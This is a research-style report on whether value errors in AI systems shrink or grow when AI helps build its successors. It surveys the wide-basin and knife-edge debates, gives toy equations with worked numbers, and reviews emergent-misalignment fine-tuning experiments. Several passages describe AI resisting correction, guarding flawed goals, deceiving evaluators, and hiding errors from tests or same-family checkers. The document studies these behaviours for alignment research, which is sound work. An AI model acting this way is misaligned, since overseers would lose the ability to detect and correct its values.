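# Observable tests of the knife-edge and wide-basin views of AI succession

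## Background: how flaws in one AI system could pass to the next

AI succession is when AI systems help build their successors. Developers make a language model mainly by training it, which means adjusting its weights, the numbers inside the model, until its outputs score better on a large body of examples or tasks. They can shape an existing model's behavior by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. People used to do nearly all of the work around these steps, but an existing model can now do much of it. It can write examples for the next model to learn from and grade that model's answers to guide its training. It can also write the code for experiments, run them and report the results.

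An AI system's successor is any later system that it helped to design, train, test or align. Alignment is how closely a system's aims and conduct match what its developers or overseers intend. A system's values are whatever steers its choices, whether or not it has an inner life. A value error is a difference between those values and the ones its developers meant it to have.

Each of these jobs can pass a value error on to the successor or remove it. Suppose a model has a slight habit of flattering its users. As a grader, it may give flattering answers slightly higher marks, and the next model, trained on those marks, will flatter more. But the same model may recognise flattery when told to look for it. Then it marks flattery down, and the next model flatters less than its grader does.

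When one AI system helps build the next, an error in the first system's values may shrink or grow in its successor. The threshold is the size of error that separates shrinkage from growth, and the wide-basin and knife-edge views are different guesses about where it lies. On the wide-basin view, the threshold is fairly large, and errors below it shrink from one system to the next. On the knife-edge view, almost any error persists or grows, so only a fully aligned first system is safe. An error that stays the same size counts as a knife-edge outcome, because a more capable successor can do more damage with the same flaw.

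The two labels are shorthand. Many authors hold views between the two, and several of those discussed below apply the wide-basin view to one kind of AI system and the knife-edge view to another.

### The case for a wide basin

In mathematics, a basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a process reaches the same end state, much as rain that falls anywhere in a valley ends up in the same lake. In *Corrigibility*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2017) used this idea to argue that a first AI system need not be perfect. Corrigibility is a disposition to accept and assist correction by human overseers. *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines it more narrowly as a tendency for AIs to let humans change their values. A corrigible system in Christiano's sense not only tolerates an off-switch but also helps its overseers find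 out whether they built the right AI, keeps them informed and leaves them in control.

Christiano concedes that an agent will generally prefer to build other agents that share its preferences, so one with a distorted copy of its overseer's preferences tends to pass the distortion on, and errors in copying may add to it. A corrigible agent is different, he argues, because it prefers to build agents that share the *overseer's* preferences. Even with only a rough idea of those preferences, it can tell that the overseer would want that idea improved. Errors in its understanding therefore shrink as long as its disposition to defer is intact, and a range of imperfect starting points leads to the same place. Christiano compared the resulting chain of successors to a walk along the bottom of a ravine, where others had imagined a balance beam.

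He did not think the ravine would be very hard to reach. A system can predict that people want a robot to stop when they press the button, or that they dislike being lied to, without a detailed model of human values. These predictions should also improve as systems become more capable.

*Corrigibility* attaches three important caveats to its wide-basin view. First, Christiano allowed that some changes that are small by any ordinary measure would still push a system out of the basin, and he gave developers the task of arranging training so that likely successors avoid them. Second, he granted that learned corrigibility does not adequately protect against a learned system's failures on unfamiliar inputs. Third, he excluded agents that have their own long-term values and accept correction only because it happens to serve those values. If such an agent's values diverge even slightly from the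 overseer's, the two become adversaries, so Christiano takes the knife-edge view of these agents. They are hard to distinguish from corrigible agents in practice, because both can behave identically as long as nothing brings their values into conflict with the overseer's wishes.

In *0. CAST* (2024), Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defended a version of the basin that relies on a different mechanism. CAST stands for "corrigibility as singular target". Harms does not share Christiano's expectation that corrigibility will emerge by itself from training a system to satisfy people's immediate preferences. He wants developers to train for corrigibility alone, because he thinks almost every other useful goal gives an agent a reason to protect that goal, whereas corrigibility gives it none. An almost-corrigible system should therefore help its makers when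 they try to make it more corrigible. In this version, people do much of the correction through slow training on adversarial examples (test cases built to provoke bad behaviour), and the system assists them.

Harms also named an opposing force. Corrigibility may be "anti-natural", so that almost-corrigible systems learn to be less corrigible over time, and he could not say which force would be stronger. In November 2025 he added a warning to his own series that the basin metaphor has a critical flaw, because two systems can be almost equally corrigible in behavior yet have very different internal designs. A nearly corrigible network might become fully corrigible only if its developers rebuilt it on another architecture, and nobody can guarantee that such a large change would bring it closer.

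Roger Dearnaley makes a bolder claim in *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*. He holds that any sufficiently capable AI that starts close enough to alignment will work out for itself that it should go on learning what people value, whether or not its developers designed it to. He lists three requirements for the process to converge:

- The system must be willing to change whatever it uses to rank outcomes, and must stay willing after many changes, for as long as a real mismatch remains.
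- The changes must aim at what people want. The system has to understand that people would want it aligned, which is easy, and it has to care, which is where it must already be approximately aligned.
- Repeated changes must make net progress and must not carry the system out of the basin along the way. Dearnaley regards this as a large research project in its own right, so the AI and the people working with it need considerable skill.

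It is hard to make an AI system willing to change its values, because any consistent ranking of outcomes comes out best by its own standard. A system that judges a proposed replacement by its present values will always reject it, and one that judges by the replacement values will always accept. Dearnaley argues that the system has to treat the choice as an open scientific question and gather evidence about people. He also warns that if one update removes the system's understanding that further updates are needed, improvement stops for good, at a point worse than the one before. One bad generation could therefore end the convergence even in a basin that is otherwise wide.

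Two things make the argument less reassuring. First, it depends on the philosophical claim that a constructed thing takes its purpose from its maker's intentions and so has no interests of its own to defend, and Dearnaley reports that some readers did not find this convincing. Second, he thinks a language model trained simply on a great deal of human writing would very likely pick up human-like self-interest and would almost certainly start outside the basin. Developers would have to deliberately train it into the basin before the rest of the argument applied.

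### The case for a knife edge

The opposing argument has two parts: small value errors have very large consequences, and agents do not repair them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written on AI risk, made the classic case for the first part when he claimed that human value is fragile. Human values have many components, and he argued that some of them, though not necessarily all, are so important that losing just one would leave a future with almost nothing of worth in it. One of his examples is a mind with every human value except a dislike of repetition, which might find the single best experience available and replay it forever. Another is an agent that values everything people value except conscious experience, and so fills the future with real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy.

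The fragility claim depends on powerful optimisation. A system that pushes very hard towards a goal will sacrifice anything the goal leaves out, while a weak system with the same omission does limited harm. The claim is therefore about how much harm an error does, and the other part of the argument addresses whether the error grows.

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function is the numerical ranking of outcomes that an idealised agent tries to maximise. In the usual example, a machine that exists to make paperclips predicts that changing its goal would lead to fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to prevent the change. The same reasoning applies when an agent builds a successor. The agent judges candidate designs by its current values, and a design with corrected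 values scores worse by that standard, so the agent has a reason to pass on the flaw in its values. It may make mistakes in copying them, but those mistakes are no more likely to move the successor towards human values than away from them.

This tendency has exceptions. Omohundro described the drives as present "unless explicitly counteracted", and discussed unusual systems that would want to modify their own utility functions. Christiano expected such systems to become normal, because overseers would prefer an AI not to guard its goals, and an AI that follows their preferences will not guard them.

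*Corrigibility Transformation* (2026), a later paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tries to construct the exception on purpose. It assumes that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to resist changes. Its method replaces the ordinary training signal with a score for how well each action would have served the original goal if the system had rejected all updates. An agent trained on that score gains nothing by blocking an update. A modified version extends this property to any new agents the first agent creates, which is the case that matters for succession. The method produced the intended behaviour in gridworlds (small simulated mazes) and in language models, where it was applied through written instructions. These results show that not every goal leads an AI to resist correction, but not whether the training laboratories actually use produces goals compatible with correction.

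Christiano and Omohundro disagree about less than their slogans suggest. Christiano accepts that an ordinary goal-directed agent passes on its errors, and Omohundro accepts that some agents would not. Their main disagreement is over which kind of agent training produces, and whether anyone can tell the difference in time.

### Whose values the basin surrounds

Wei Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, pointed out a gap in the wide-basin argument that would remain even if every step were correct. A corrigible AI moves towards what its overseer wants, but the overseer may be wrong. Dai's examples include people who give too much weight to a contemporary ideology, people who avoid arguments against their moral beliefs, and people who are careless about the new experiences or self-modifications that powerful AI makes possible. If people can be mistaken about their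 own values, the overseer and the corrigible AI together form an agent with a distorted version of the overseer's true values. For that combined agent to reach a good outcome, there would have to be a broad basin around human values too.

If there is a wide basin of attraction around human values, Christiano's case for preferring corrigibility is weaker, because an AI that tries to learn those values directly could also start with errors and recover. Without such a basin, corrigibility preserves the overseer's mistakes.

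One commenter guessed that the basin is very thin along some dimensions and very thick along others, and that a sufficiently careful process could stay in the thick part. Dai doubted that humanity would be careful enough, given how few people study the problem. Another commenter replied that corrigibility at least avoids locking in a wrong answer early. Dai answered that an overseer who changes their mind in bad ways could lock in bad values through a perfectly obedient AI. A further comment was that the process might lead to any of several quite different stable outcomes, because the AI influences the society whose members correct it. People could approve of each step at the time and still reach an outcome that people today would reject.

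If the basin is thick in some directions and thin in others, a single number for the size of a value error is too coarse to test the views, and an experiment on one type of error may provide little evidence about another. An experiment can measure how far a successor departs from what its developers specified. That is evidence about the basin around the overseer's intentions, but not about Dai's further basin.

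### Gillen's objection and the replies

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (Jeremy Gillen, December 2025) is the most detailed recent attack on the basin idea. Gillen grants that people and AI working together will fix every flaw they can see. But iterative repair needs visible signs of a problem and enough understanding to design a fix that will hold outside the test, and Gillen expects this "fuel" to run out before the important errors are gone.

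Gillen compares the task to building a new type of cargo ship with only a lake to test it on. The builders can find and fix leaks and drag on the lake. But the customer needs a ship that can survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, and lake tests can't show how a rusted bolt will behave under storm load. Shipbuilders therefore use theory to estimate the worst stress that waves can produce and work out how strong each part must be, then test the parts one by one. Gillen thinks AI developers have little more than guesswork about how training relates to behaviour in very different situations.

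Some errors in an AI system may not show until it has been involved in a laboratory's research for some time. By then it has helped to run, say, ten large projects, designed improvements to itself that engineers approved, learned from its mistakes and thought hard about why it acts as it does. Gillen gives two human examples. Someone may not notice a desire until they can fulfil it, or may defer to an imagined mentor until they know more than the mentor does. Fixing the errors that are visible can make matters worse, because the easiest remedy for bad behaviour is to train against examples of it, which removes the behaviour along with the evidence of what caused it.

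According to Christiano, a corrigible AI should report such problems. Gillen replies that the AI, like its developers, can only speculate about what it will be like after the most important changes in its circumstances. He concludes that the iterative path is "near guaranteed to fail". Nobody has measured this risk, and his estimate is a considered judgement that he reached by imagining designs that would pass every available test and go wrong later. He admits that inventing flaws this way can produce implausible ones and inflate the estimate.

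In the comments under Gillen's essay, a reader asked why there couldn't be a middle ground, where the AI starts to run into a problem and flags it before it takes hold. Gillen agreed that this could happen in some cases, such as when the AI's estimate of how much its overseer knows changes gradually, but he thought most cases would be more abrupt. The reader replied that people who lose their religion often do so in stages, with plenty of warning. Gillen thought this was a decent comparison, with the developers in the role of a pastor who tries to catch doubts early.

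In the same exchange, Gillen was asked whether the objection rested on a mere assumption that the AI has no corrigible motivation underneath. He said that this was closer to a conclusion. He argued that many different motivations fit the same training data and pass the same tests, so training is unlikely to happen to pick one without serious flaws, and there are whole classes of flaws that the repair process does not reliably remove.

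Dearnaley, also in the comments, argued that the fuel need not run out, because the AI can do more of the correcting as it becomes more capable. On this view, convergence requires only that people and AI together make net progress. Gillen agreed that some almost-aligned systems would correct themselves, but replied that those systems never had the important flaws, which are the ones a system would still endorse after thinking them over.

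That reply helps specify a useful test. A model may, on reflection, reject its own sloppy reasoning or careless flattery, so if successive models show less of these faults, both sides can say they expected it. Gillen would find it much harder to explain a decline in an error that the model treats as one of its own aims.

Dearnaley also objected to the ship analogy. He argued that engineers can sail a ship on the ocean for half an hour on a calm day and then study the readings. They can also corrode sample joints in warm seawater, so that a month causes as much corrosion as ten years would, and then load the joints until they break. Safety engineering consists largely of dull procedures like these, in his view, and he sees no reason why AI should not have its own. Gillen holds that extrapolating from safe tests to unsafe settings takes theoretical competence that the field does not yet have.

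Another exchange concerned a chain of successors in the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*. In one of its endings, a company trains a system called Safer-1, whose written reasoning people can read, and tries different training environments to see which goals each produces. It uses what it learns to train Safer-2, which then oversees the building of the much smarter Safer-3. People can no longer follow Safer-3's reasoning, and each later system oversees the next. Gillen objects that the early steps select for reasoning that looks corrigible to the people reading it, that a system can look corrigible in many ways without being so, and that from Safer-3 onwards the developers depend entirely on Safer-2. If he is right, the outcome of the chain depends on an error that was already present, but that people could not see, at the last point where they could check.

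Gillen observes that developers can test AI systems while those systems have little control over their situation and have not yet thought about how to improve themselves, but that both conditions gradually end as AI takes on more of the research. While people still supervise the work closely, they can discard a bad model with little loss and try again, so it is best to measure the threshold before that changes.

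## Theory: what each view predicts, in numbers

The equation below shows, for a simple case, what a threshold would look like in researchers' data. It is an illustration made for this report, and its numbers are round figures for easy arithmetic, not estimates of any real system.

Let e be the size of the present system's value error. Suppose for now that errors come in only one kind and that a test can read off their size, for instance as the share of test decisions in which the system departs from its developers' intentions. Then:

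next error = e + r·e·(e/c − 1) + b

- r is the repair rate, the fraction of a very small error that one round of succession removes.
- c is the threshold in the simplest case, where no new error comes in.
- b is the new error that each round adds, such as a bug in the grading or a flaw in fresh training data.

The two views differ on the middle term. When e is far below c, the bracket is close to −1 and a round removes nearly the full fraction r. Repair weakens as e approaches c, because a more flawed system is a worse judge of what needs fixing, or is less willing to fix it. Repair stops when e reaches c, and above c the system's help makes its successor worse.

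With r = 0.5, c = 0.4 and b = 0, if the first system has an error of 0.3, the next two have errors of 0.263 and 0.217. If the first system has an error of 0.5, the next two have errors of 0.563 and 0.677. The gap between the two chains grows from 0.2 to 0.46 after two rounds.

On the wide-basin view, c is much larger than the first system's error and b is small. *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction* presents a strong version of this view, in which even quite crude approximations to alignment should converge as long as they contain a certain bare minimum. That would put c close to the top of the scale.

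On the knife-edge view, c is close to zero. If c is 0.02, an error of 0.03 grows to 0.038, 0.054, 0.10 and 0.30 over four rounds. If c were 0.4, the same error would halve roughly every round. The equation also covers the goal-guarding agent that Omohundro described, which has a repair rate of zero, so its successor inherits all of the old error plus any new error from that round.

### New error in every round

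Every real training process adds some new mistakes, so b is above zero. With b = 0.03 and the other values as before, errors settle near 0.07, where repair removes as much as each round adds, instead of shrinking to zero. The threshold falls from 0.4 to about 0.33. A system that starts at 0.35 would have recovered with b = 0, but now its error rises to 0.358 and then 0.369.

Both levels come from setting the change per round to zero, which gives

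e = (c/2) · (1 ± √(1 − 4b/(r·c)))

The minus sign gives the level where errors settle, and the plus sign gives the threshold. As b increases, the two levels move closer together until they meet at b = r·c/4, which is 0.05 in this example. Above that value, repair never keeps up with new error, so even a perfect first system eventually leads to a badly flawed successor.

This changes the usual knife-edge claim that only a fully aligned first system is safe. A narrow basin also puts a low limit on b. With c at 0.02, the limit is 0.0025, a twentieth of the earlier figure. A very narrow basin is therefore a reason to doubt that perfecting the first system would be enough. But developers can lower b with more careful training and perhaps raise r with better checks, so how much error a chain can tolerate depends partly on how they run it.

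The early rounds can be misleading. Suppose two laboratories each start with a perfect system, and one adds 0.03 of new error per round while the other adds 0.06. Over five rounds the errors are:

| New error per round | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.056 | 0.062 | 0.066 |
| 0.06 | 0.060 | 0.095 | 0.118 | 0.137 | 0.152 |

In both rows the error at first rises by less each round. It levels off in the upper row, but in the lower row it crosses 0.2 in the tenth round, then speeds up and passes 0.4 in the twenty-first. A short experiment that found slowing drift could not distinguish the two cases unless it also measured how much error the chain can repair.

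### What a test has to vary

An experiment with a single starting error gives one point on the curve. If an error of 0.3 falls to 0.263, the threshold is above 0.3, but it could be 0.31 or 0.9. If an error of 0.5 rises, the threshold is below 0.5. Two teams could therefore test the same model without making a mistake and reach opposite conclusions, with one reporting a wide basin after planting a mild flaw and the other reporting a knife edge after planting a severe one.

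A test of the two views must therefore vary the size of the starting error. It should include a copy of the model with no planted error, because that copy's error after one round is b. For each other copy, researchers can subtract b from the change in error and divide by the starting error. If the equation holds, the results plotted against starting error lie on a straight line that starts at −r and crosses zero at c. For example, with b = 0.03, a starting error of 0.1 moves to 0.0925 and one of 0.35 moves to 0.358. The calculation gives −0.375 and −0.0625, and a line through these points reaches zero at 0.4.

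Such a test would need a lot of data if the planted errors were mild. The fall from 0.1 to 0.0925 is less than one percentage point, so researchers would need more than 12,000 independent test decisions for each model to detect it at two standard errors. That number does not account for differences between training runs, which they could measure only by repeating the training. Larger planted errors are easier to follow, unless they are so close to the threshold that the change per round is again near zero.

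The constants will also change as systems improve. A more capable system may understand its developers better, which would raise r and c, but it may also be better at protecting whatever flaw it has, which would lower them. A threshold measured in a small model is therefore a starting estimate for a larger one, and a trend across several sizes is more useful than any single value.

### Errors in many directions

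The equation treats value error as one number, which is too coarse if, as the reply to Dai suggested, the basin is narrow in some directions and wide in others. The AI safety researchers Steven Byrnes and Rohin Shah debated whether a basin is plausible at all when a system can drift in so many directions.

Byrnes started from the premise that a basin requires a pull back towards corrigibility in every direction a system could drift. If there were a million such directions, and each independently had a 99.999% chance of having this pull, the chance that all of them had it would be about 1 in 22,000.

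Shah replied that the same reasoning would also imply that a risky AI system is very unlikely to stay risky, since it could drift towards safety in many ways too. A long list of claims is improbable only if the claims are independent, and one common reason can make them all true. Here, that reason would be that an intelligent system understands what it is doing and chooses changes that keep it corrigible. Similarly, most ways of handling a drinking glass would break it, but people usually avoid them.

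Byrnes agreed that one good reason would be enough, but he did not think anyone had one. The argument for the basin relies on the system to monitor itself, and some changes might escape the monitoring, weaken it, or alter the system's idea of what corrigibility is. In his example, an AI adopts its supervisor's attitudes and so comes to care about the supervisor's best friend. It then decides to help the supervisor with everything except an attempt to hurt that friend, so it is no longer corrigible, even though no step looks like a betrayal. He admitted that this was a made-up story about a human-like machine, but said the argument for the basin seemed to rest on one too.

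Shah thought this was a problem for any goal, not just corrigibility, and he expected goals to become more stable as agents became more intelligent. Byrnes answered that a system may become dangerous before it is intelligent enough to keep its goals stable.

Another participant pointed out that they were discussing two claims at once, that a fully corrigible system stays corrigible and that a partly corrigible one helps to supply what is missing. The threshold depends on the second claim. Shah did not think counting directions was evidence against that claim, because the system chooses those changes itself. He was much less sure how accurate the first version must be. He pictured an agent with a 95% correct definition of corrigibility that helps its makers reach 100%.

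Byrnes's counterexample was an agent that always does what its supervisor wants, except that it will not cause the extinction of Amazonian frogs. The agent might seem more than 99.9% corrigible, because the exception will almost never matter. But it would resist any attempt to remove the exception, so it might be better to call it 0% corrigible.

The frog example is more useful for designing experiments because it shows why the kind of error matters as well as its size. In the notation above, c could be large for errors in understanding what people want and close to zero for errors the system would defend.

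A single score can conceal this. Suppose a system has an error of 0.10 in a direction where c is 0.4 and an error of 0.03 in a direction where c is 0.02, with r = 0.5 and no new error in either:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error where c = 0.4 | 0.100 | 0.063 | 0.036 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Error where c = 0.02 | 0.030 | 0.038 | 0.054 | 0.100 | 0.298 |
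| Average | 0.065 | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.060 | 0.154 |

The average improves for two rounds while the more dangerous error nearly doubles. Researchers who published only the average would report progress until the third round. To detect this, they would have to plant several kinds of error, including one that the model treats as its own aim, and report each separately.

The exchange doesn't settle how strongly the number of directions counts against the basin. It counts heavily if the directions behave independently and hardly at all if one disposition controls them. Experiments could test which is closer to the truth. If one disposition controls the directions, models that repair one kind of planted error well should tend to repair the other kinds too.

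### Errors that tests cannot see

Repair also depends on detecting departures from corrigibility, and nobody has a perfect way to measure them. Byrnes said that if developers had one and corrected every departure it detected, he would accept that the system would become corrigible and stay so, however many ways it could depart from corrigibility. Training reliably improves what it measures, but a deceptive system can score as well as a corrigible one on the available measures.

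A supporter of the wide basin can answer that feedback becomes finer as training goes on. A model that has learned never to lie, but not that it may lie to protect people from murderers, will eventually get bad marks for the missing exception, so having half of a value creates pressure to acquire the rest. This answer covers any mistake that eventually shows up in graded work, but not the kind Gillen has in mind, which would show up only in situations the graders never see.

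Suppose a total error of 0.30 consists of 0.20 that tests can detect and 0.10 that they cannot, and each round halves the detectable part but leaves the hidden part unchanged. After five rounds, the error measured by tests has fallen by 97%, to about 0.006. The total error has fallen by only 65%, to 0.106, and nearly all of what remains is hidden.

The result is worse if training hides some errors instead of removing them. If half of the visible error that disappeared had only become hidden, the total error would end at 0.20, but the test score would still fall by 97%.

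Developers can detect part of the gap with a held-out test, one that nobody used while training or improving the model. New questions of a familiar type will mostly catch memorised answers. Finding a value error that training has hidden requires new types of situation, such as longer tasks, higher stakes or an apparent absence of supervision. Even then, a model that recognises the test may behave well only while it lasts, so a good result lowers the estimate of hidden error but not to zero.

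### Two published models of drift

The equation above leaves out the people and firms around the AI. Two published models include them, and in both models, the surrounding conditions matter more than how well aligned the first system was.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, treat alignment as a quantity between 0 and 1 that needs constant upkeep. Their equation for its rate of change is, in words:

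change in alignment = human safety work + alignment inherited from human data − η × measurability gap

The measurability gap is the distance between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check. Some work costs more to check than it is worth, such as every line of a huge program that an AI wrote. Other work cannot be checked at any price, because it is too complex or its effects take too long to appear. Agents receive no correction in either case, and η sets how fast they then diverge from what people intended. The inherited term reflects the luck of training on human writing, which carries many human values.

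The present level of alignment does not appear on the right-hand side of the equation, so a nearly perfect system and a poor one drift at the same rate, and the model has no threshold. The outcome depends on whether upkeep exceeds drift. Catalini and colleagues expect the gap to widen, because computing power grows faster than people's ability to check what it produces. They also note that safety work draws on the same scarce experts as work on making systems more capable. If they are right about the gap and upkeep does not grow with it, even a fully aligned first system only delays the decline.

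Their model also covers AI that checks other AI, which would have to do much of the repair in a long chain of successors. Such checks become cheaper as computing power grows, so firms have a reason to use them in place of human experts. The gap then appears to close. But a checker with the same design as the system it checks tends to have the same blind spots, so a plausible falsehood from one is likely to get past the other. The model represents this by multiplying η by a correlation penalty much greater than 1. Even if AI checkers really did shrink the gap to a fifth of its size, a penalty of 10 would make drift twice as fast as before.

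The penalty is an assumption, and the model has no measured value for it. On the wide-basin view it could be small, particularly if the checker comes from another developer or was trained differently. Researchers could estimate it by collecting one model's known errors and comparing how many get past a checker from the same family with how many get past a checker from an unrelated family. A large difference would mean that a successor's approval of models in its own family is weak evidence.

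In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) borrow from evolutionary biology to model families of AI systems that share weights and infrastructure. In each generation, which is one cycle of training and deployment, every running copy either spends some of its resources on a service to people ("aligned" behaviour) or uses everything to multiply ("self-directed" behaviour). Occasionally a shock, such as a fault in the shared weights, hits every copy in a family at once. People then restore some of the copies, favouring those that helped them.

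Helping people is costly in a normal cycle but acts as insurance against shocks. The families that grow fastest over the long run are therefore often ones that mix the two kinds of behaviour. If restoration is the only support that people give, the share of aligned behaviour that selection favours is

aligned share = p/k − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(a/h)/(2s − 1)

with any result below 0 counted as 0 and any result above 1 counted as 1. Here p is the chance of a shock in each cycle, and k is the fraction of its resources that a helpful copy gives up. The accuracy with which people pick out helpful copies is s, which must be above one half. The ratio a/h compares the family's ability to restore itself with people's ability to restore it. (These letters replace some of the original ones, which would clash with r and c above.)

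With a 2% chance of a shock and a 4% penalty, selection favours an aligned share of 0.5 if people pick with perfect accuracy and the family cannot restore itself. The share falls to 0.38 if people pick correctly only 90% of the time. It drops to 0.01 if the family can also restore itself 30% as well as people can, and to zero if it can do so slightly better than that. Below about 75% accuracy, selection favours no alignment even if the family depends completely on people.

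In this model, a long chain of generations ends at the same aligned share from any starting mix that includes the favoured type. That resembles a very wide basin, but the final aligned share may be one half or zero. It also changes as AI systems become more self-sufficient, so a chain that looked stable for many generations could lose its alignment without any change in how its developers trained the first system.

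Lo and Zhao find a threshold in how people behave at the start. The practice of picking out helpful systems can survive only if enough people already do it, because it takes effort and much of the benefit goes to everyone, which tempts people to leave the work to others. Lo and Zhao also find that heavy penalties combined with imperfect evaluation can favour systems that merely appear aligned, and that alignment imposed by control can erode after the controls end.

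The population model reduces alignment to one kind of helpful act, and no AI system in it designs or trains another. Unlike natural selection, developers can plan what to train, so they could keep an aligned line going at a loss. The model is therefore better evidence about commercial pressure over many generations than about whether one system repairs the next.

Both models give researchers reason to record the conditions of a succession experiment as well as its starting error. An error that shrinks when human experts check each round may grow when copies of the AI model do the checking. If a report omits who did the checking, readers can't tell which of these cases the experiment measured.

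### Four measurements and what each view predicts

Researchers can compare value errors across models of different sizes, plant errors on purpose and study them, look for errors in situations outside the usual tests, and track errors over repeated rounds. The last column of the table gives a result that both views predict.

| Measurement | Wide-basin prediction | Knife-edge prediction | Result that fits both |
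|---|---|---|---|
| Change with scale | Larger models have smaller errors on held-out tests and accept correction more readily | Larger models protect their remaining errors better, so correction takes more effort or fails | Larger models score better on the tests their developers used |
| Repair of planted errors | Errors up to a fairly large size shrink in the successor, including ones the model treats as its own aims | Even small errors of that kind persist or grow | A careless habit that the model itself rejects disappears, or a very large error survives |
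| Generalisation beyond tests | Improvement carries over to unfamiliar situations at nearly full strength | Improvement stops near the edge of the tests, and hidden error stays or grows | Improvement carries over to new questions of a familiar type |
| Drift over rounds | Chains with different starting errors approach the same low level | Chains with different starting errors stay apart or spread further apart | A chain that starts near zero rises slightly over its first few rounds |

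Change with scale is the hardest of these to interpret. A more capable model is better both at doing what its developers want and at working out what a test rewards, and either could raise its score. Resistance to correction is more informative. Researchers can plant the same aim in models of several sizes and use a held-out test to measure how much retraining each needs to lose it. If larger models need less retraining, that supports the wide-basin view, and if they need more, it supports the knife-edge view.

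Testing the prediction about drift requires at least two chains that start at different levels. A single chain that settles at a low level fits a wide basin and a narrow basin with a lucky start equally well. If chains that start at 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30 all end near 0.07, a lucky start is a poor explanation.

The pattern could also be mixed. In every measurement, errors of understanding might shrink while small conflicting aims persist. That would support the wide-basin view for errors of understanding and the knife-edge view for conflicting aims, so no overall average would describe the pattern properly.

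### How far one result should move opinion

The standard way to weigh a result is with the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the result if one view is true divided by its probability if the other is true. Multiplying someone's earlier odds between the two views by the Bayes factor gives the odds they should hold after seeing the result.

Suppose a laboratory reports that its new model scores better than the last one on the laboratory's own alignment test. This result might be 90% likely on the wide-basin view. On the knife-edge view it is perhaps 80% likely, because developers can remove the errors they see even when they can't see the important ones. The Bayes factor is 0.9/0.8, or about 1.13, so a person who began at even odds should now give the wide-basin view 53%. The report is good news about alignment but very weak evidence about which view is correct.

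A harder test is whether a small planted aim that the model defends shrinks over three rounds, as measured in unfamiliar situations. If the chance of that is 60% on the wide-basin view and 10% on the knife-edge view, the Bayes factor is 6, and a 50% credence in the wide-basin view rises to 86%. A favourable result is less likely here than in the easier test, even on the wide-basin view, but it moves opinion further because it is so unlikely on the knife-edge view.

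Weak results add up if they are independent. Ten such results, each with a factor of 1.13, would take a person from even odds to about 76%. But ten better scores on similar tests are not independent, because a hidden error that escapes one test will probably escape them all. Together they may provide little more evidence than the first.

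## Experiments that plant an error and retrain over one or more rounds

The most direct way to measure repair is to plant an error in a model, train the model further and see how much of the error is left. Most such experiments cover a single round, and their new training data comes from people or from a different model. They therefore measure how well training on outside data removes an error, not whether the flawed model would help to remove it.

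The usual planted error is emergent misalignment, which is broad bad conduct that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer programming requests with code that contained security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI widened the experiment. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned models on these answers and scored each model on 44 unrelated test questions. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical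 acts. Wrong answers in any of the eight fields made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

The same thing happened under reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Graders that rewarded wrong answers in one narrow field made the reasoning model o3-mini misaligned well outside that field. This matters for an AI system that grades its successor, because scores alone caused the misalignment, even though they carry far less information than a full set of written answers.

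To find out why this narrow training has such broad effects, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into components that people can often interpret. One component, which they called the toxic persona, responds to the speech of morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in misaligned models reduced their misalignment. They argue that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from human writing, and that training on bad advice makes one of the nastier characters more active, which also brings out the rest of that character's behaviour.

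This is some evidence on the dispute between Byrnes and Shah about whether a model's possible errors vary independently or one disposition controls them. Here one disposition controls a great deal but not everything, since nine other components also affected misalignment, and different bad datasets produced different mixtures of bad behaviour.

### How much bad data it takes, and how little good data

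Wang and colleagues also varied the share of wrong answers in a dataset fixed at 6,000 examples. Misalignment appeared at 25% wrong answers for health advice, but not until 75% for code. These are thresholds for creating an error in one round of training, and they do not show whether the error would grow in the next. Wang and colleagues warn that other work has changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares of bad data.

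With 5% bad data, the model still scored zero for misalignment on the test questions, but the toxic persona was already noticeably more active. A developer who relied on those questions alone would have missed this early warning sign and passed the model.

Wang and colleagues quickly repaired the GPT-4o that they had trained on insecure code. They fine-tuned it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, though they give the total as 120 examples in one place and 200 in another. Misalignment fell to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous answer. When they used correct health advice instead, which is unrelated to code, misalignment fell to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

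Retraining on the health advice seems to have corrected the model less thoroughly than retraining on secure code. It removed the broad misbehaviour, but the model still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to normal after 180 steps. Wang and colleagues say their result covers only this one type of misalignment.

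Later work mostly confirms that outside repair succeeds. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), researchers misaligned each of three open models in twelve ways, then tried twelve realignment treatments on every resulting model. Misalignment was low after most treatments, whether or not the treatment was related to the original bad data.

The speed of realignment is in serious doubt, though. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Abhinav Rao and colleagues also saw almost immediate realignment at first, but traced most of it to differences in the length of the training answers. After evening out the lengths without changing the meaning, they could push models through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. If that holds generally, a few good examples may change the style of a model's answers before they change much else. The cycles also suggest that realignment does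 not make a model resistant to becoming misaligned again in the same way.

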